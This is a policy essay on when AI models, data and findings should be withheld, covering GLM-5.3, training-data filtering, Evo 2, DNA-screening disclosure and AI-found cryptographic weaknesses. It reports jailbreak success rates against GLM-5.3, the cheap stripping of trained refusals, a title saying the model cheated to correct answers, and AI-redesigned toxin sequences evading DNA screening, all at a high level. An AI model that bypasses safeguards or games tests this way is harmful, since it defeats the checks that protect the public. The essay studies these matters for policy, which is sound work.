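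Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Claude's safeguards can still be bypassed, as the Amazon researcher had shown in June. The bigger difference is what a developer can do after a bypass. Anthropic can add a filter or close an account. Z.ai had built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, the journalists Baptista and Chen report, but these protect only the copy on Z.ai's servers. By Vonk's account, someone with their own copy can remove the model's trained refusals for about $1,200.

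The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.3 and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular, a security company that has tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it 13 simulated multistage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

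In other tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model could compare the altered code with the memorized version, which would not help with software that was not in its training data. This matters to the water team because much of the software in treatment plants is proprietary, so an attacker might find GLM-5.3 less useful there than its scores on open-source code suggest.

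### How much risk GLM-5.3 added

GLM-5.3's benefit to criminals should be measured against GLM-5.2, which was already free to download, rather than Mythos Preview, which they could not use. By that measure, GLM-5.3 did add some capability. It managed a few complete takeovers, while GLM-5.2 had managed none, and Z.ai reports that its scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. Skilled hackers could already do such things, so the people who gained most were probably those with some skill but not enough to build an attack unaided.

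Nobody has shown how many real attacks have resulted. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that a lack of catastrophic misuse should not count as evidence of safety, because abilities were advancing quickly. That is reasonable for a new model but becomes less convincing with time, because if no evidence could ever weaken the argument, it would justify withholding the model forever.

Advocates of open models reply that someone else would soon have released a similar model. The measured gap between open and closed models gives this some support. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, put the gap for GLM-5.3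 at six to seven months. The estimates differ because the tests differ, but all are under a year.

Restriction can still be useful when the gap is short, because defenders can fix a lot of software in six months. But the gap is the time the next developer took to catch up, which depends partly on what each developer chooses to release. If every company reasons that another will publish anyway, each may release a model that all of them would have preferred to hold back. The argument that others will publish anyway is strongest for a company that can name a comparable public model and weakest for one whose model would be the first of its kind, which was closer to Z.ai's position in August.

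When the water team first decided to withhold its weights, it may have been right that nobody could get a similar tool. That may no longer be true, so the team should now run GLM-5.3 on the same test systems. If the two models find mostly the same flaws, withholding the team's model protects very little, and the team should release it or find a different reason to withhold it. If the team's model still finds many more flaws, the restriction remains defensible.

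### The defence of open models, and who profits

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. A town's water utility could run it on its own computers without sending details of its control system to a foreign company. How far this offsets the danger depends on how quickly each side can act. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find many and install the repairs, so the attacker will often be quicker when both get a model on the same day. Two weeks of early access for selected partners does little to change that.

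Other arguments for openness do not depend on cybersecurity. Vonk often recommends running models locally because nobody can then take them away, as happened to customers who lost Fable 5 in June, reprice them or quietly change them. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper and is now at the Tony Blair Institute, calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). This is consistent with her earlier position, since she had always counted the loss of openness as a drawback.

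The companies in this dispute all stand to gain from the policy they favour.

| Company | Position in 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warned about GLM-5.3 and restricted Mythos Preview | Sells access to closed models, which free ones undercut |
| OpenAI | Its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced cyber skills | Also sells closed models, though it gives away gpt-oss |
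| Z.ai | Released GLM-5.3 | Its market value depends on its reputation for strong open models |
| Nvidia | Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models | Sells the chips that people need to run them |

Z.ai's share price shows its financial interest. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the shares rose more than 2,000% between the company's listing in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. Such interests are a good reason to give more weight to results from AISI and other government testers, which sell neither kind of model, though having an interest does not make anyone's argument wrong.

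### The tiered proposal

A year before GLM-5.3 appeared, Özcan and colleagues wrote *Beyond the Binary* for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They want developers to base a model's openness on an assessment of its risks, and to open a capable model only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Less risky models could be fully open, and vetted users could get controlled access to riskier ones.

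They were right that the main obstacle is the lack of a common standard among developers. One company can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another releases something similar after little testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of open models to put safeguards in place before release, since they cannot monitor use afterwards, but signing it is voluntary. Z.ai's two-week delay was a kind of tier, but the company set its own timetable and then released the weights to everyone.

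The proposal also reverses the European principle by requiring the developer of an advanced model to provide evidence for opening it instead of a reason for withholding it. This makes sense for the few models that could plausibly help someone cause a disaster, because a mistaken release cannot be undone, while a model withheld by mistake can still be released later. Applying the reversal to every capable model would be excessive, because a university team cannot prove that nobody will ever misuse its work and can afford far fewer tests than a large company. Whoever sets the tiers should therefore shift the burden of proof to the developer only when there is some evidence that the model has a dangerous ability.

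### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Developers may be able to avoid choosing between openness and safety by removing dangerous material from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, with no measurable loss of ability on unrelated ones.

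The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker would. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail far sooner. Filtering therefore addresses the main objection to open weights, that people can cheaply remove a model's refusals, because removing them does not expose knowledge the model never learned.

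A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or if the model could search for it. The models in the study were also fairly small, and a larger one might piece together what the filter removed.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for cybersecurity. Facts about particular pathogens appear in a small share of all text, but finding flaws in software is hard to separate from writing it. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to later training, so filtering the base model's training data would not have prevented the improvement. Leaving hacking practice out of the later training might have limited it, though a model that is very good at repairing code will always be somewhat useful for attacking it.

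### Evo 2 and the viruses left out

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used the same approach for a model of DNA. Evo 2, released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from across the tree of life, and can predict the effects of mutations and generate new sequences. Its developers published the weights, the code and the training data. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of the training data. As intended, Evo 2 did poorly when they tested it on these viruses.

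This restriction closes one component so that the others can be open. It also makes the model less useful to scientists who study vaccines and need a model that works well on human viruses. The protection is weaker than it was for the filtered language models. In late 2025 James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people and restored part of the missing ability, including for a virus that was in neither round of training. They could do this because the genomes are in public databases and they needed little data. Leaving data out of training gives limited protection if anyone with the right skills can download the data and train the model on them.

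### Tiers for pathogen data

In *Science* in 2026, a group of biosecurity and AI researchers proposed controls on the data themselves. Their "biosecurity data levels" are modelled on the biosafety levels that set how securely laboratories handle each germ. Most biological data would stay fully open. Increasingly strict limits would apply to the small share that could contribute most to dangerous abilities in an AI model, and researchers would work with the most sensitive data under close control.

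Data that link changes in a virus to changes in what it does deserve more protection than a genome alone, because a model can learn from them which changes matter. The proposed method is much the same as letting approved researchers analyse hospital patient records on a secure server. The proposal has no legal force, but a Horizon Europe project could probably follow it by restricting such data under "any other constraints".

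Controls of this kind can do little about data that are already public, so they would matter mostly for future experiments. They also work only if databases in other countries adopt similar rules. Controls can also delay the response to an outbreak. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. If vaccine developers had needed to apply for that genome first, more people could have died. This is a strong reason to keep plain genomes open, even for dangerous viruses, and to provide a fast route to the restricted data in an emergency.

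## Two cases: protein design in 2025 and cryptography in 2026

The tiers proposed for pathogen data had a small precedent. In October 2025 Microsoft and its partners published a study of a weakness in how DNA orders are screened, but let only vetted scientists see the riskiest details. In late 2026 AI companies faced a similar choice over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Anthropic published one set of results in full. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a second set without naming the algorithms involved. The EU's openness rule did not govern these decisions, so the six premises apply to them only by analogy.

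### Coordinated disclosure

Both cases draw on coordinated disclosure, the security profession's norm of delaying publication of a flaw until the people who can fix it have had time to do so. Security researchers call a flaw a "zero-day" until a fix exists, because defenders have had no days to prepare.

Without a deadline, a company could ignore a report of a flaw for years while its customers stayed exposed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days for a fix and then publishes the flaw even if it hasn't been fixed.

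A flaw is hard to keep secret once people know it exists. In July 2008 Dan Kaminsky announced a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses, the same day software makers released fixes. He planned to explain it at a conference a month later and asked others not to speculate. Within two weeks another researcher had publicly guessed much of it, and a security company that already knew the details briefly posted them.

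### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make custom DNA screen orders to prevent customers from buying the gene for a poison. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested this screening with the biochemist David Baker, as a case study for an October workshop at the University of Washington. They used AI to redesign ricin, a toxin from castor beans, and sent the sequences to four synthesis companies. Virtually all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. Because nobody made the proteins, it is not known how many would have been toxic.

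At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, held up the paper and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz's team took the advice. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz recounts that they treated the weakness as a zero-day and spent ten months working confidentially with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Microsoft generated test sequences, and the makers of the screening software repaired their products, which then caught almost all potentially hazardous sequences. Microsoft went public only after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

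The team then had to decide how much to publish. It spent weeks consulting government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The first version the team sent to *Science* was so vague that nobody could have reproduced the study, and the journal rejected it. Horvitz was not surprised, because the team had been trying to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

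*Science* accepted a version with a system of controlled access and published it on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). As far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system for an information hazard before.

### How the IBBIS scheme works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, runs the access scheme. Researchers who want the withheld material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research.

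IBBIS can limit which data and code an approved applicant receives. The team sorted the material into several tiers by potential hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Before receiving anything, users sign an agreement suited to what they request, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and running the scheme permanently. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. The scheme also allows the material to be declassified when the risks subside.

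In principle, this avoids the main weaknesses of data offered "on request". Figures on how many people apply, how many succeed and how long they wait would show how well it works.

But the scheme is less independent than it may look. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists an IBBIS employee, Tessa Alexanian, among the contributors, along with staff of companies that make DNA or screening software. A scientist who suspects that the fixes work less well than reported would therefore have to apply to an organisation that helped write the paper and that Microsoft pays to run the scheme. Reviewers with no ties to the project would ease this worry. The non-disclosure terms may also prevent a scientist who finds an error from explaining it in public, because doing so could reveal restricted material.

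### Whether the screening team had to withhold its details

In 2023 the case for secrecy was strong. The team could name the harm: someone might obtain the DNA for a toxin from a company whose screening had missed it. The design tools were open-source, so a skilled person could already have done what Microsoft did, but an article would have told many more people that it worked. Secrecy also gave the companies time, which they used to fix their screening.

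By October 2025 most of that reason had gone, but some danger remained from companies that had not installed the fixes and from sequences that the fixes still missed. Wittmann and colleagues report that detection of the variants most likely to keep their function was greatly improved but not perfect. A smaller danger justifies a smaller restriction, and the team now published the finding and its account of the fixes, withholding only part of the data and code.

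*Science* deserves some of the credit. The rejected version would have withheld the details from everyone, although controlled access was possible. The editors insisted that other scientists be able to reproduce the study, which pushed the team towards a milder restriction that probably gave up little safety.

The provision for ending the restriction is weaker. In its account, Microsoft gives no date for a review and does not explain who decides that the risks have subsided. A fixed review, perhaps once a year, would suit this material because design tools and screening software are both changing quickly, and data from 2023 may soon be of little use to an attacker.

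### The lattice results of November 2026

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. No such machine exists yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already issued replacements, known as post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard mathematical problems about lattices.

An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found new results about these problems, and on 16 November Anthropic shared them with several cryptographers on a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). On 30 November Anthropic published four papers. One describes a method that a quantum computer could use against lattice problems of the kind behind the two standards, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The panel released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice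 Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

CIRG found that the attack does not break the standards. Even against their weakest settings, it would require a quantum computer to perform far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need much less computation but are still far from feasible.

Withholding the papers would therefore have prevented no practical harm. The best argument for Anthropic to withhold them is that somebody may improve the attack, which CIRG expects to happen soon. But only an enormous improvement would threaten anyone, and publication also lets defenders look for the same improvements and lets NIST change its standards early if it has to. An early change matters for data that must stay secret for decades, since an enemy can record encrypted messages now and wait for a way to read them.

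Anthropic had made the same choice in July. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it publicly described two attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use.

### What outsiders could check

Because the lattice papers were public, specialists with no connection to Anthropic could judge them at once. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) the next day. He compared the conditions the attack requires with the sizes the standards use, and concluded that organisations using the standards did not need to act yet. He also warned that changing systems in a hurry could cause more harm than leaving them alone.

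Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A reader does not need to trust Anthropic or follow the proof to know the conclusion follows from the formal statement. But the formal statement also has to match the paper's claim. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that only AI models had made that comparison when the papers came out. Anyone who can read Lean can repeat it, since both versions are public.

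In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), written about the July attacks, the cryptographer Matthew Green distinguishes attacks that people can test by running them from those that would take too long to finish. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the finder can hand over the code and let anyone check whether it recovers the secret keys. When an attack only slightly reduces an infeasible amount of computation, nobody can run it to the end. A Lean proof then helps, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

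CIRG also asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each, which companies seldom publish. Reports of failed attacks can't help attackers much, but defenders can learn from them which systems have survived a serious attempt. It is hard to see a safety reason for withholding most of this information.

### The weaknesses announced in December

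On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Later that day eight large technology companies supported the call, and the NSA and two other US government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

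Many readers assumed that the notice was about the lattice papers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) corrected them the next day, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the separate discovery behind the notice new and valid. The agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and he referred reporters to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why it was secret.

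On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

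### Testing the secrecy premise by premise

Someone who could break the cryptography in use today could read private messages or impersonate a bank. It is less clear how close anyone is to doing so. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses defeat the algorithms completely or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind them.

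Outsiders have to rely on the word of the companies and two governments, which is better than relying on the companies alone. But the British confirmation is not fully independent. The NCSC heard about the discovery from Washington, and it is unclear from Whitehouse's remarks how far British experts had checked the mathematics themselves.

It is also uncertain how long the weaknesses will stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones, but if they did, a third laboratory could well find them too. The companies themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. In cyber tasks generally, open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about six months. Cryptographic research may be harder to copy, but Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until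 the end of 2030. A year of secrecy would protect Anthropic and OpenAI, which plan to finish by mid-2027, much better than it would protect an organisation on the British timetable.

Even a short delay has some value, though. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later. New cryptography protects future messages but not the copies already stored, so each year without a working attack lets some of the secrets in those copies go out of date.

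The announcement itself may have helped rivals by revealing that there was something to find and that it lay in the mathematics rather than in a programming error. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families in question, was affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer working only from the public notice, guessed that common elliptic curves were the problem and that RSA might serve as a stopgap. If he is right, the companies kept little from a capable attacker by refusing to name the algorithms. Otherwise, people who followed his advice may be replacing the wrong systems first.

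This drawback is real but limited. The post-quantum standards replace both families, so an organisation needs to know which is weak only if it can't replace everything, for example because it has old equipment and a small budget.

A milder restriction was probably possible. Anthropic had given independent cryptographers two weeks with the lattice papers before publishing them. A similar panel could assess the secret findings under a confidentiality agreement and report how serious they are without explaining how they work. The joint statement mentions only the US government as a recipient, although Prince's remark shows that at least one other company knew something.

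The loss to science is harder to judge. Cryptographers cannot look for related weaknesses in other systems, or design around a problem they have not seen. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the companies cite, accepts that people may need time to protect deployed systems before publication. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she distinguishes caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing research, which she opposes because adversaries would continue theirs. The distinction is sound, even though she co-founded a company, named in the article, that sells encryption products.

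It also applies to the companies' announcement that they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Depending on how they do this, honest cryptographers outside the companies may lose a research tool that the companies' own staff keep. Goldwasser argues that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open scrutiny, and that this scrutiny will suffer if only a few laboratories have the best tools.

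Finally, the joint statement sets no date or condition for publishing the methods. The natural time to publish would be when most important systems have moved to the new standards, and the companies could commit to reviewing the decision every six months until then. The secrecy is plausible as an emergency measure, but nobody outside a small group can confirm that it is necessary.

### Why the companies published one set and not the other

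The most obvious difference between the two sets of results is practical danger. In July and November Anthropic published attacks that could not yet harm anyone. In December it withheld findings that affect cryptography in use. Use alone can't explain the withholding, because lattice standards are also in use, and one of them now protects about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare. If the companies applied the same rule both times, the withheld weaknesses must be much closer to a workable attack than the lattice result. They may instead have applied a stricter rule because the government asked them to, and an outsider cannot tell which.

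The three decisions also differ in who has to repair the problem.

| | DNA screening, 2025 | Lattice results, November 2026 | Other weaknesses, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learned early | Workshop attendees, then synthesis companies | Several cryptographers | The US government |
| What the public received | The article, without the riskiest data and code | Papers and machine-checked proofs | Confirmation that the weaknesses exist |
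| Who can check the claim | Scientists IBBIS approves | Anyone with the expertise | People the companies or governments brief |
| Who has to act | Synthesis companies and software makers | Researchers and standards bodies | Almost everyone using the affected algorithms |
| How the restriction ends | Declassification when risks subside | It ended on publication | No stated date or condition |

A fairly small number of companies had to fix the problem, so Microsoft could stay silent until it was mostly fixed. Silence would not have worked in December, because millions of organisations need to change their systems and few will spend the money without a reason. The government had to announce a danger before anyone had removed it, which coordinated disclosure tries to avoid.

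In the confusing week that followed, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026). CyberScoop blames the confusion on the lack of detail, which left room for increasingly alarming speculation. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Mallory Knodel puts more of the blame on impatient commentators and AI hype. When CIRG put up a website promising a statement, people took the existence of a review panel as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel advises that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

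Each explanation fits a different part of the story. People who waited a few days for the lattice papers got a full answer, but they are still waiting to learn which algorithms the December findings affect. The NSA could have prevented some confusion, at no obvious risk, by stating on 2 December that its warning was unrelated to the lattice papers.

### Proving a result without revealing the method

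Researchers can also use cryptography to prove that they have a result while keeping the method secret. Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this idea, called a zero-knowledge proof, in 1985.

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. She wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. Ben puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. They do this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

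Ben has to take part in this version, which would be impractical for a journal's readers. Researchers can replace his random choices with numbers that a fixed function calculates from Anna's commitment. If she changes her commitment, the numbers change unpredictably, so she can't choose convenient ones. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check.

The same approach works for a secret computer program. Imagine a team whose program does a certain calculation in one million steps, when the best public program needs ten million. It could proceed as follows:

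1. The team publishes a digital fingerprint of the program, which ties the team to that exact program without revealing it.
2. The fingerprint determines 1,000 test inputs, so the team cannot select easy ones.
3. The team runs the program on those inputs.
4. It publishes a proof that the program with this fingerprint takes at most one million steps and gave the right answer every time.

A program that failed on 1% of inputs would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests. But the team might secretly try thousands of slightly different programs until one passed by luck, so a careful proof would use more tests.

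Google kept a major advance in quantum computing secret to prevent misuse. In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, an article about results hidden in zero-knowledge proofs, Manon Bischoff concludes that the secrecy backfired. The case gives little support for withholding a method, even when a proof takes its place.

### What such a proof does not give other researchers

A zero-knowledge proof shows readers only that the million-step program exists. It doesn't show why the program works, whether the idea applies to other calculations or how much further someone could improve it. The cryptographers who judged the lattice attack needed this kind of information because the main question was whether a better version could threaten the standards. A zero-knowledge proof would have established only that the attack exists.

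The proof also covers only the exact claim stated. If that claim uses an odd definition of a "step", a valid proof may still mislead people, much as a Lean proof can be correct about the wrong theorem. The proof system needs to be secure as well. Many compact systems rely on elliptic curves and would be a poor choice for proving that elliptic curves are weak, but others avoid them.

Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle have used such a proof in December, but they would have had to publish the claim they were proving. Claiming that they could break a particular algorithm faster than anyone thought would have revealed which algorithm it was, and they wanted to keep that secret. They could have proved something vaguer, for instance that at least one algorithm on a list of ten has a weakness of a certain size. Outsiders could then have confirmed that the danger was real without trusting anyone's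 word, but the proof would not have helped them decide which systems to replace first.

Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for closed AI models. Someone who sends a question to a company's server normally cannot be sure which model answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. A developer that keeps its weights secret could use such a proof to show that the model it sells is the one an outside evaluator tested. The evaluator would still need enough access to test the model properly.

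## Who decides and how a justification is checked

The people who withhold part of an AI project usually judge for themselves whether withholding it is necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government about their December findings, but most university teams and companies decide alone. Outsiders can seldom prove a decision wrong, because the evidence they would need is often in the withheld material. For example, they would have to run the water team's model to know how many flaws it finds.

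Self-interest makes this worse, because a team may profit from secrecy or want the attention a release brings. But outside review would be useful even if every team were honest.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why well-meaning people release too much when each can act alone. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The most optimistic member has in effect decided for everyone. Something similar happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

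Suppose several laboratories have each found the same method of attack, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each decides independently and in good faith, but has a 20% chance of wrongly choosing to publish. The chance that the method is published is 20% with one laboratory, about 67% with five (1 − 0.8^5) and about 89% with ten.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that material is wrongly withheld when publication would do more good than harm but any one of five parties can block it. This might apply to the sepsis records if the hospital, the university, the company and two other partners all had to agree to share them.

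| Who decides | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a useful release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 20% | 20% |
| Any of five can release | 67% | 0.03% |
| Any of five can block | 0.03% | 67% |
| A majority of five | 6% | 6% |

A single holder makes more mistakes than a majority would, even if the holder is unbiased. If the holder profits from secrecy and wrongly withholds useful material half the time, four better-informed outsiders who favour release cannot correct those mistakes, because they do not have the material.

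Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone discuss the decision first, or defer to the group or to an institution. Someone who cannot consult the others can still ask why nobody else has acted, and treat their restraint as evidence against acting. The student in Munich acted in line with this advice when he dropped his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2 after talking to other researchers.

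The example exaggerates the danger if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they have all read the same reassuring study. If they always agreed, five would be no riskier than one. Conformity can also preserve a mistaken consensus. A vote is hard to arrange when the water team does not know who else has built a similar model and asking would reveal its own. An outside body that sees the work of many teams can compare them more easily.

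### Funders

A Horizon Europe team must justify closed data in its data management plan, so the funder is the first outsider who can question the reason. In the European Commission's optional template for these plans, teams explain why they cannot share a dataset, "clearly separating legal and contractual reasons from intentional restrictions". They also state how long any embargo will last and whether they need a committee to rule on access requests.

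A reviewer can use this separation to decide which restrictions to question. The sepsis team cannot change data protection law, but a reviewer can ask why a product plan requires the records to stay closed for five years rather than two. The funder may reduce the grant if the team breaks its open-science duties. But its review is limited because it normally sees only the team's own description of the data, and an official with dozens of projects is unlikely to test whether a milder restriction would have worked.

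In guidance on its 2023 data-sharing policy, the US National Institutes of Health lists reasons for withholding data that it generally does not accept, such as that a dataset is too small or that few people are likely to use it. Such a list is easier to apply than a general standard because an official can reject a listed reason without knowing the field.

### Ethics and data access committees

Before research on people starts, ethics committees check the risks to participants and the consent form, so they can stop a team from promising patients more secrecy than the research needs. Most are poorly placed to judge whether someone could misuse the results. Under American federal rules, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they weigh its risks. The water team would probably not go before such a committee, since it does not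 study people.

In 2020, Stanford University began a trial that required researchers seeking AI grants from one of its institutes to describe the risks of their work to society and how they would reduce them. A panel responded before the money was released. Horizon Europe applicants similarly have to say in a security self-assessment whether anyone could misuse their results. Early review happens while a team can still change what it builds, but it cannot replace a review at publication because nobody knows at the start how capable the model will be.

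At the end of a project, data access committees decide who may use restricted data. They typically ask who the applicants are, what they plan to do, whether the patients' consent covers it and how they will keep the data safe. They do not usually ask whether the data should be restricted. At the European Genome-phenome Archive, a large store of genetic and health data, the institution that deposits a dataset names the committee that controls it. The members may therefore be the scientists who collected the data, and may compete with the applicant.

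The European Health Data Space will reduce this conflict by giving the decision to a public body, which will be legally required to rule, normally within three months, and to explain a refusal. A university committee usually has no comparable deadline, although a team could adopt one voluntarily.

### Journals

Journals have power over authors because they can refuse to publish. As a condition of publication, *Nature* and its sister journals require authors to share data and code "without undue qualifications" and to tell the editors about any restriction when they submit. The editors can make exceptions, as they did for AlphaFold 3.

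The AlphaFold 3 case also shows how little a reviewer may see. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the article and signed the critical letter to *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code during the review and did not get it, according to the letter. A journal that lets authors withhold code from the public could at least require them to let reviewers use it in confidence. *Science* used its power better when it rejected the first version of Microsoft's study of DNA screening and accepted one with controlled access.

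Journals have no power over AI companies that publish on their own websites, where many of the most important results now appear.

### AI conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to include a checklist with every paper and rejects papers without one. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. If the conference accepts the paper, readers can see the justification.

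In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors whether they provided open access to their data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. It encouraged them to do so but accepted "no" as an answer. "Papers cannot be rejected simply for not including code", it stated, unless the code was the paper's main contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

Another question concerned models and datasets with a "high risk for misuse". Authors had to describe safeguards for releasing them responsibly, such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. NeurIPS recognised that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and asked only for a "best faith effort".

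The checklist usefully makes authors state a position in public. But authors who withhold code can write that it is proprietary, and reviewers have no standard for deciding whether that reason is sufficient. Authors who withhold a model for safety also do not have to show that it is dangerous. A conference could easily fix this by asking authors who answer "no" which less restrictive option they considered.

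### What frontier developers must publish

The companies that build the most capable models mostly work outside these systems. The law now requires some of them to publish safety documents, and the rules on what they may leave out resemble the "as closed as necessary" principle.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

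A developer may redact these documents where "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer judges necessity first, and the law does not provide for anyone to routinely compare the published and unredacted versions. An investigator could, however, check the retained information later.

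The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger check. It would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards, and to show state officials the protocol on request with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's rule on redactions.

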